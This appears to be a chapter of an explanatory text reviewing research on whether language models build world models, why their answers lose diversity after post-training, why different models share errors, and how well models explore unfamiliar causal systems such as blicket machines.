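In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training text was 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token such as "A4", and the text contained nothing about rules, colours or a board. Because a disc can change colour many times, the list of moves shows which squares are full but doesn't directly show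 who owns them.

After training, the first choice of this model, Othello-GPT, was illegal only once in 10,000 moves. It had not memorised the games, because there are far too many. To confirm this, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate on games with the missing opening was still only 0.02 per cent.

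They then trained probes, the simple classifiers that other researchers have used to look for truth in language models, to classify each square as empty, black or white from Othello-GPT's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, was wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than its error rate of 27 or 28 per cent on a network with random weights. A slightly more complicated probe, a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network.

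In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes work well after all if they sort discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. This made it much less likely that the second probe had computed the board itself from a list of moves stored in the activations. The new labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a network that uses them needs to learn the rule only once.

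Li and colleagues also had better evidence than the probes. They paused Othello-GPT partway through its calculation, adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the calculation continue. If the network used its internal board to predict moves, its predictions should then match the legal moves for the altered position. Before the change, the predictions differed from those moves by 2.68 on average, counting both missing and wrong moves. Afterwards they differed by 0.12. In 1,000 further cases, the researchers altered the board to positions that can never occur in a legal game, and the difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training text could have contained those positions, so the predictions must have come from some general way of getting from a board to its legal moves.

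The copying and majority claims do little to explain this result, which later work has extended to full-sized language models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, also recovered the board's layout when trained on Othello.

Researchers often say that such a network has a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) says that in this field the term usually means an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. By that definition, Othello-GPT has one. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello-GPT result as a reason to attribute some understanding to language models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the experiments show the network using a representation to predict moves, and that calling that representation a world model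 adds nothing to the case for understanding.

### What probes and interventions can establish

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it or even computed it, since the information might already be obvious from the input.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to deal with the second problem. One first measures how well simple features of the input predict the answer, which gives a floor, and then how well the complete input predicts it, which gives a ceiling. The useful figure is

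share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 means that the network has recovered 25 per cent of what there was to work out if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but 80 per cent if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.75. Garg applied the idea to four well-known claims, that language models represent geography, truth, the user's background and the Othello board. Some held up, but the text itself explained much of the evidence for others.

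Interventions such as Li's test whether the network uses the information, since changing information it doesn't use would not change its predictions in the expected way. But to get a visible effect, researchers sometimes have to push the activations far beyond their normal range, and a push that strong might work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Goodfire enlarged its circles to many times their natural size when it steered Llama from one month to another, and calls its own account incomplete for that reason. The Othello experiment is more convincing because changing one disc led the network to get nearly the whole list of legal moves right, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

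Even a clean intervention tests a model only on the task at hand. Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict legal moves, but this doesn't show whether it would use the same board to learn something else about the game.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, put this kind of question to a model of planetary motion. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, which also accounts for many things other than orbits. For masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force is

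F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error at all. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used something like Newton's law should have needed only a few examples.

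Its predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit them, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None made physical sense. In one, the force depends on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

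Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello in this way. They gave every board a random label, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether two different lists of moves that lead to the same board got the same label. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as the 0.71 scored by one with no such training. Other types of network did gain from learning the moves, but all of them tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still recovered "enough of" the board, in their words, to give the right set of legal moves.

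This is consistent with Li's experiment. A disc that affects no legal move doesn't help a network predict legal moves, and Li and colleagues had found that the discs that influenced a prediction were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. Their network computes a board, but the training task determined which parts of the board it computes well and what it can do with them.

The orbit results can be interpreted similarly. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is small, so each planet follows an ellipse. A model that fits Kepler's ellipses will predict as well as one that calculates Newton's forces, so nothing in the training text would lead it to calculate forces instead.

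*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Liu and colleagues first found a flaw in the earlier set-up. Vafa's model read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that position 3,000 is next to position 3,001, and it never learned this well. A model that can't measure distance can't calculate a force that depends on it. They therefore trained new models on plain numbers, adding some random noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions a model could see, and used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. The table gives the R² of the best probes.

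| Past positions the model can see | Forces | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model represented the ellipse almost exactly. With only two, it couldn't fit an ellipse and instead represented the forces almost exactly. The same type of network can learn either description, depending on how many positions it is given. These results come from probes in a simplified set-up with one central body, and the study doesn't show that the second model would pass Vafa's test on new tasks.

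Liu and colleagues describe the first model as a mere curve-fitter that in effect memorises its training data. That seems too harsh, since fitting an ellipse to the orbit of a planet that was not in the data is a computation, and Kepler's laws were a scientific discovery. The model with 100 positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The argument from learned abstraction therefore needs qualifying. Training for prediction can lead a network to compute something general, but it favours whatever predicts best from the available input, which may not be the process that produced the data.

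### Are statistics and algorithms rivals?

Fitting a straight line to a few hundred pairs of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit is elementary statistics. The result is the formula F = 9/5 × C + 32, which also gives the right answer for temperatures that were not among the pairs. Statistics produced the formula, so it would be odd to ask whether the result is statistics or a formula.

Nanda's network is the same kind of case. Its developers adjusted its weights to reduce the average loss on 3,831 examples, so everything in it came from statistics. But the weights now carry out an algorithm that works on about 8,900 sums that were not in the training data. This is compatible with Farrell and Shalizi's view that models are coarse-grainings, because a simplified representation can keep a rule for addition.

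The useful disagreement is about how widely a learned method works. A program that only counts phrases can't work out a new sum. Llama 3 8B's overlapping rules do much better but have gaps. The circles in the small network cover almost every case, though only for one operation and one modulus. A researcher can find out how widely a model's method works by testing it on cases that weren't in its training text, but can't predict the result from the word "statistical".

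None of this weakens the truth claim much. If the text follows a false rule consistently, a network that learns to compute what produced its text will learn that rule as readily as a true one. Most of Krestnikov's models did this.

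## Why different models give similar answers

A model that had learned the web's text perfectly would give answers as varied as that text when sampled at temperature 1. People who call chatbots "the average of the internet" usually mean that their answers are bland and alike. If the answers are like that, something has removed variety that the web contains, and the models are not faithful summaries of it.

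### Seventy million claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. The study tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as nuclear weapons, and others were people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". Another model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million individual claims, and a program grouped claims that imply each other, so that two wordings of the same claim counted once.

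Counting the groups would give a claim made once as much weight as a claim made in every essay. Wright and colleagues therefore used a measure that ecologists apply to species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim takes up 85 per cent of the output and the other three take up 5 per cent each, D is 1.8, so the four claims offer less variety than two equally common ones would.

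Sample size also matters. A few hundred claims may include nearly everything a repetitive model produces, but only a small part of what a varied source contains. The researchers estimated how much of each source's range its sample covered, then shrank the samples until their coverage was equal.

For comparison, the study ran the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same procedure. Every model was less diverse than the search results, even though the method probably understates the diversity of search. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, with sharp rises for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Giving a model web pages to draw on also increased diversity. In an earlier version of the analysis, which used 20 search results, it raised the average D from about 1,055 to about 1,794. It helped most on topics where the search results were themselves diverse, such as those about the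 United States.

Even an exact copy of the web's distribution might look somewhat narrow in this comparison, so models could still be faithful aggregates of the web despite offering less variety than 40 web pages. A search engine tries not to return the same page twice, while a training corpus repeats the basic facts about a topic many times. The study also used a common sampling setting, top-p 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens at each step.

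Wright and colleagues found that larger models gave less diverse answers. This is harder to explain by saying that models learn their training text badly, because larger models fit that text better and so should be more diverse. All the models they tested had been through post-training, which is a more likely cause.

### Time is a river

Opinions and creative writing are a different test, because there is no set of facts to cover. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They chose 100 and had each model answer each one 50 times at temperature 1. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail.

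One study compared answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers to unrelated requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity, and identical answers score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

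The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers of 25 models formed two clusters on a chart, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, they compared pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat themselves, but a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of this than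 the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The metaphors about time were split less evenly than "two clusters" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 2,150 answers and found a river in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent. In a new set of answers from 15 more recent models, 81 per cent used a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

It is still unclear how many people would write about a river. The comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus, and if nine people in ten would choose it, the models are matching human frequencies very well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Other creative tasks provide some evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models'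 responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

### Where the variety is lost

Comparing a chatbot with its own base model requires no human answers, because both learned from the same web text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. They took 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task, including summaries, school mathematics and stories.

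The Think model first learns from 2.3 million worked answers that two other models wrote. Instruct starts from that point and learns from more varied examples. Both then go through preference training and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero goes through only reinforcement learning. The table shows what share of the base model's variety of meaning remains after each stage.

| Model | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
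|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Pretraining therefore can't explain most of the narrowing in these models. The reinforcement stage can't either, at least when developers apply it directly to a base model. The largest single loss of diversity came from training on example answers written by two other models. Like pretraining, this pulls a model towards the distribution of the text it sees, but that text came from two models instead of millions of people. After this stage, Think is in a sense still a good summary, but of a much smaller set of writers.

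Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can raise or lower a model's diversity, bringing it closer to that of the examples. After training on more varied examples, Olmo's Instruct model regained some of the diversity that the Think model had lost.

In the story task, Think used a much more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were more alike. An AI judge still preferred the stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Someone who reads a single story therefore gets a better one, and would have to read many to notice the lack of variety.

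Losing some of the variety was also an improvement, because a base model makes many different mistakes, and a model that stops making them will give more uniform answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by measuring variety in correct answers alone. That narrowing accounted for less than a tenth of the loss on one set of programming problems, around 60 per cent on school mathematics, and 83 per cent on tasks with strict instructions about format.

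Narrowing does more harm when the favoured answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues think the models settle on the misconception that the question tests. If so, the majority claim is still partly right, even for models that have been through post-training.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

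In preference training, people choose between pairs of responses, and psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference, which they call typicality bias, makes chatbots' answers more uniform. They used a base model to calculate the probability of each response in 6,874 pairs that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful.

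Zhang and colleagues describe a rater's score for a response y as

r(y) = true quality of y + α × log P(y)

where P(y) is the probability that the base model gives the response, and α measures the strength of the bias. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, and zero would mean no bias. Preference training looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution is

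new P(y) ∝ P(y)^γ × exp(true quality of y / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ affects their relative probabilities. A γ of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, except that training has built the change into the weights.

The first column shows the probabilities a hypothetical base model assigns to four equally good metaphors for time. The last row shows the value of the measure D for each column.

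| Metaphor | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 72% | 93% |
| Thief | 25% | 18% | 6% |
| Weaver | 15% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Candle | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Even if no rater thinks rivers make better metaphors than candles, a slight preference for the familiar is enough to make models favour rivers when the penalty is weak, because γ grows as β shrinks. The same effect is more worrying for facts. If raters can't tell which of two answers is true, their scores won't favour the true one, and training will favour whichever answer is more common in the base model.

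The estimates of α are less certain than the algebra. Of two equally correct responses, one may be clearer, and clear writing may also be more probable, so part of what Zhang and colleagues measured could be real quality. They also asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to continue poems. The diversity score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 after training on example answers and 10.8 after preference training. About 70 per cent of the loss came before preference training, so preference training was not the main cause in this example. Typicality bias may still have contributed indirectly, if the example answers came from models that had already learned from raters.

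*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve raters. It argues that reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers simply because it maximises the average reward. RL-Zero's 93 per cent suggests that this effect can be small, although the figure was 88 per cent for the versions that learned from whether their programs passed tests.

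### Asking for five jokes

If post-training only lowered the probability of unusual answers, a different request might still produce them. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers at once, each with its probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model asked for one joke is likely to give the most typical one. Asking for a list should produce more variety, because even a typical list of jokes contains different jokes.

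In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. After preference training, Tulu kept about 24 per cent of its base model's diversity when asked directly and about 67 per cent with this method. When asked directly to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet kept producing California and Texas. When it listed states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public training corpus. Claude's weights evidently still contained something like the frequencies of web text, but its usual answers did not follow them.

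Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from asking for a list. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking a model for all the answers it could give.

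Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a single request to tell the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This more than tripled one measure of diversity across the set of answers. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so some of the gain in diversity came from new phrasing of the same ideas.

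Asking for a list doesn't fully restore diversity either. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories were much less diverse, even when the models brainstormed first or wrote several stories together. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the problem can't be fixed after training, but their evidence is weak because the only change they tested was to stop Think from reasoning before it answered.

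### Is blandness a product choice?

Lin counts the idea that a language model is "the average of the internet" among six common misconceptions. Lin thinks the idea contains some truth but blurs the distinction between the distribution a model has learned and the samples a product shows its users. Lin writes that bland output "usually reflects product choices", such as low temperature, training that favours generic phrasing and the same hidden instructions for everyone. Lin therefore considers it a mistake to treat blandness as mathematically inevitable.

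The evidence supports Lin's view that similar answers are not inevitable. Base models also learn by predicting tokens, yet their outputs are far more varied, and RL-Zero's outputs stayed varied after further training. Variety also depends on how people use a model. Lin describes the artist Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images and exhibited about 20. In a study of more than four million artworks, the average novelty of AI-assisted work fell, while the most novel work became more novel.

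Low temperature is a poor explanation for the similarity. Jiang and colleagues found their high similarity scores at temperature 1, and most pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 when they raised the temperature to 2 and used a method intended to keep the text coherent. In principle, sampling at temperature 2 would undo a sharpening of γ = 2, but it would also raise the probability of misspellings and nonsense, which post-training had rightly lowered.

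The choices that matter most are probably those developers make in post-training. Lin's list includes them, but users can't reverse them with a setting. Users can recover much of the variety by asking differently, but few do, so most get the bland answer, whether or not it is mathematically inevitable.

Jiang and colleagues leave open why models from rival companies become bland in the same way, but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes. Typicality bias would also make the models' answers similar, since it pushes each model towards the most common answers in its base model, and base models trained on similar web text will have similar common answers.

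### The same wrong answer

Different models make similar mistakes, which makes it unsafe to check one model's answer against another's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. In a second set of results, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more than others, as did accurate models from different companies. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer from nine wrong options.

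Language models apparently share errors more than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters under the formula for correlated voters, while three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

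Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good judges would also agree to reject them, so shared mistakes may not explain all of the difference.

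Shared web text would lead every model to learn misconceptions that are common on the web, but it doesn't explain all the results on shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of two Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and weaker open ones was only 0.07, although both groups were presumably trained on much the same web text.

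Similar post-training might account for the difference. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a related result, that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters, and its title attributes this to preference training. Flawed tests could also contribute. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, while weaker models will give varied answers. This would make accurate models' errors look more alike than they are, and the studies of multiple-choice tests can't easily rule it out.

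Getting a second opinion from another company's model does little to guarantee that the opinion is independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that adding a checker from another model family did not make errors more independent. Pairing a model that tended to withhold verdicts with one that gave them more readily worked better, even when both came from the same family.

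## Finding out how an unfamiliar machine works

When several advisers share the same mistake, asking another doesn't help, and somebody has to investigate directly. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) draw this distinction between transmission, which passes on what other people have said whether or not it is true, and truth-seeking, which means acting on the world and changing one's mind when the results are surprising. They regard language models as a technology for transmission, and think that nothing in the models' training is designed for seeking the truth.

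Transmission and truth-seeking can conflict. Children who copy an adult's complicated routine often reproduce steps that have no effect on the result. This helps pass the skill on intact, but a child who copies everything hasn't learned which steps matter. Yiu and colleagues allow that transmission produces some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. They predicted that models would manage inferences like this, and would match a hammer with a nail, but would be bad at finding new uses for things, because that requires knowledge of causes.

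They also saw models as a way to find out how much anybody could learn from other people's words. If a model trained only on text can do something, then doing it doesn't require direct contact with the world.

### A teapot for a compass

The first experiment was about tools. In one problem, the models had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but the right answer was the teapot, because it has a round bottom to trace. A separate question asked which object goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler. Each model answered every question six times, once for each order of the options. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

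| | Which goes best with the tool? | Which could replace the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Random guessing would score about 33 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored far lower at replacing tools, presumably because it kept choosing the associated object, as we would expect from a program that relies on which words occur together. GPT-4's result is less clear. It scored 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that Yiu and colleagues did not conclude from the children's score that children struggle with tools.

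Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems to make it harder for models to rely on remembered answers. They also added a second associated object to each problem. For sweeping a floor without a broom, the options included a bucket, laundry detergent and a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, even when it had to assess each object in turn, and responded that a wig is not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose it every time, because hair can work like bristles.

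In their second experiment, people averaged 88 per cent and GPT-4o scored 86 per cent when it assessed each object in turn. The difference was not statistically significant. With nine options instead of four, people averaged 79 per cent and GPT-4o scored 71 per cent, this time without having to assess each object. The results for one problem fitted the original prediction well. Most people realised that a ruler could cut a cucumber into cubes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o classed the ruler as too blunt and usually chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this kind of knowledge may be hard to get without handling such objects.

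A harder test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), found larger gaps. It required models to identify the part of an object that would do the job and the property that makes it work, such as the rigid, sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box. The ten models could often pick a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60 per cent when they also had to get the details right. Language models helped annotate the database the correct answers came from, so the test may mark down workable solutions that the database lacks. Still, models seem much better at recognising a useful object than at working out exactly how to use it.

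### The blicket machine

A model can do well on questions about tools by drawing on what people have written about hair and bristles. Psychologists designed the blicket machine to remove this kind of help. The machine lights up and plays music when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. One blicket is enough under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine at once. Nobody can know in advance which objects are blickets or which rule applies.

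Four-year-olds who played freely with the machine worked out how to make it go. They were also thorough. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that children performed about 12 actions on average, whichever rule the machine followed.

Yiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA written descriptions of the tests children had carried out. The models failed to work out the rule. Sometimes they cited the researchers' earlier articles about blickets as the source of their answers, although no article could have shown which objects worked on this machine.

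These models had only read about other people's tests. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let newer models run their own tests in a text game. At each step, a model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and sees whether the light comes on. The models did better with the "any" rule than with the "all" rule, and they struggled when there were eight objects instead of four. Some explored less efficiently than a program that made random moves. Most made mistakes even when given a record of perfectly chosen tests.

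Adults also tend to assume the "any" rule, whereas four-year-olds readily accept the "all" rule when the evidence supports it. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models picked up this bias from text that adults wrote. If so, the statistical gist view explains this failure well, because the models favored the kind of cause that people usually expect.

### How tests eliminate 32 hypotheses

With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets, from none to all four. Each set could go with either rule, so there are 32 hypotheses, or 2^(N+1) for N objects. Each test eliminates the hypotheses that are inconsistent with its result.

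Suppose A and B are the blickets and somebody tries the objects one at a time. The table shows what happens under each rule, assuming that a machine with no blickets never lights up.

| Object on the machine | "Any" rule | Hypotheses left | "All" rule | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | 9 | off | 23 |
| B | on | 4 | off | 18 |
| C | off | 2 | off | 15 |
| D | off | 1 | off | 13 |

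Four tests are enough to solve the machine under the "any" rule, but they leave 13 possibilities under the "all" rule. Researchers measure this progress in bits:

information gain = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

Narrowing 32 hypotheses to one takes 5 bits of information. Testing A gives 1.8 bits under the "any" rule and only 0.5 under the "all" rule.

The "all" rule is not harder in itself. Suppose the explorer instead tests three objects at a time, leaving out a different one each time. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays off without A and without B, but lights up without C and without D. The number of remaining hypotheses falls to 11, 6, 2 and then 1 over these four tests. Under the "any" rule, the same four tests would leave 11. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise found that a program that always chose the most informative test needed a similar number of actions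 for both rules. The difficulty comes largely from testing single objects first, which is a natural way to begin.

### GPT-5 against 102 explorers

Yiu and Gopnik later took part in a larger comparison, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 306 adults and renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make earlier articles less useful. A third of the adults explored a machine with four objects. They could test any combination and stop whenever they liked, and then had to identify the nexioms and choose between the two rules. Six models played the same game 24 times with each rule, always with two nexioms. To succeed, a person or model had to get both the objects and the rule exactly right.

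| | Successes, "all" rule | Successes, "any" rule | Average tests per success, "all" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who explored | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
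| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

On these counts, GPT-5 was more accurate than the people who explored, though Samiei and colleagues describe their accuracy as close. They also stress that models searched less efficiently than the best people. GPT-5 needed more tests than the six top performers, who needed 8.5 on average under the "all" rule, but slightly fewer than all the people who succeeded. The six were chosen partly for getting everything right, so no model could have beaten their accuracy.

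Part of GPT-5's advantage may be that it kept testing for longer. The 51 people with the "all" rule averaged 9.6 tests, while the 34 who succeeded averaged 11.2, so the 17 who failed averaged only about six. GPT-5's results are less independent than results from 24 different people, because its 24 games with each rule were four repetitions of each of six arrangements at temperature 0.

The older picture fits the weaker models much better. Most of them did well with the "any" rule and badly with the "all" rule, and DeepSeek Chat solved only one "all" machine. When models chose the wrong objects, they had usually misjudged only one object.

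Of the other 204 adults, half watched the tests of a person who explored, and the rest proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's. With the "all" rule, 69 per cent of the explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of the watchers and 12 per cent of those who proposed tests. Seeing the results of their own tests therefore helped people a great deal. This supports what Yiu and colleagues had said about acting on the world, since a model in pretraining, like the watchers, has only the results of tests that other people chose.

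### Harder machines

A test with four objects and two rules is very simple. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every ordinary blicket machine, even with five objects. The researchers then changed the rule without warning after the machine had lit up three times. Claude still gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of the 14 failures, it stopped testing just as the rule changed, before it had seen any sign of the change. It could nearly always revise its answer when it saw contrary evidence, but it did not always keep looking for it. When the new rule required three objects together, its accuracy after seeing contrary evidence was 80 per cent.

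People also tend to stop looking once they have an answer they like. In a 1960 experiment, researchers told participants that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and participants had to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but that triple fits both rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it gets a yes despite breaking the suspected rule.

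In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to eleven models. A reasoning version of Qwen3-32B proposed about one triple that contradicted its current guess for every seven that agreed with it, and solved 41 per cent of the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed about two contradicting triples for every three that agreed, and solved 73 per cent. Encouraging models to consider counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent, so brief advice in a prompt can improve how they search.

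The most demanding of these tests, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gives models from late 2026 a simulated system that is failing, such as a greenhouse whose output has dropped. A model has 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls will restore the output. The controls have realistic names and units, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so book knowledge about greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

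GPT-6 Astra found a repair and correctly explained the fault in 43 per cent of cases, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 with 17 per cent. GPT-6 Astra found a repair, with or without a correct explanation, in 53 per cent of cases. A short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them did almost as well, with 51 per cent. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in the right direction in 89 per cent of cases, but tried a working repair in only half. In the other half, it usually lacked a second control or the right dose. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of systems with two independent causes.

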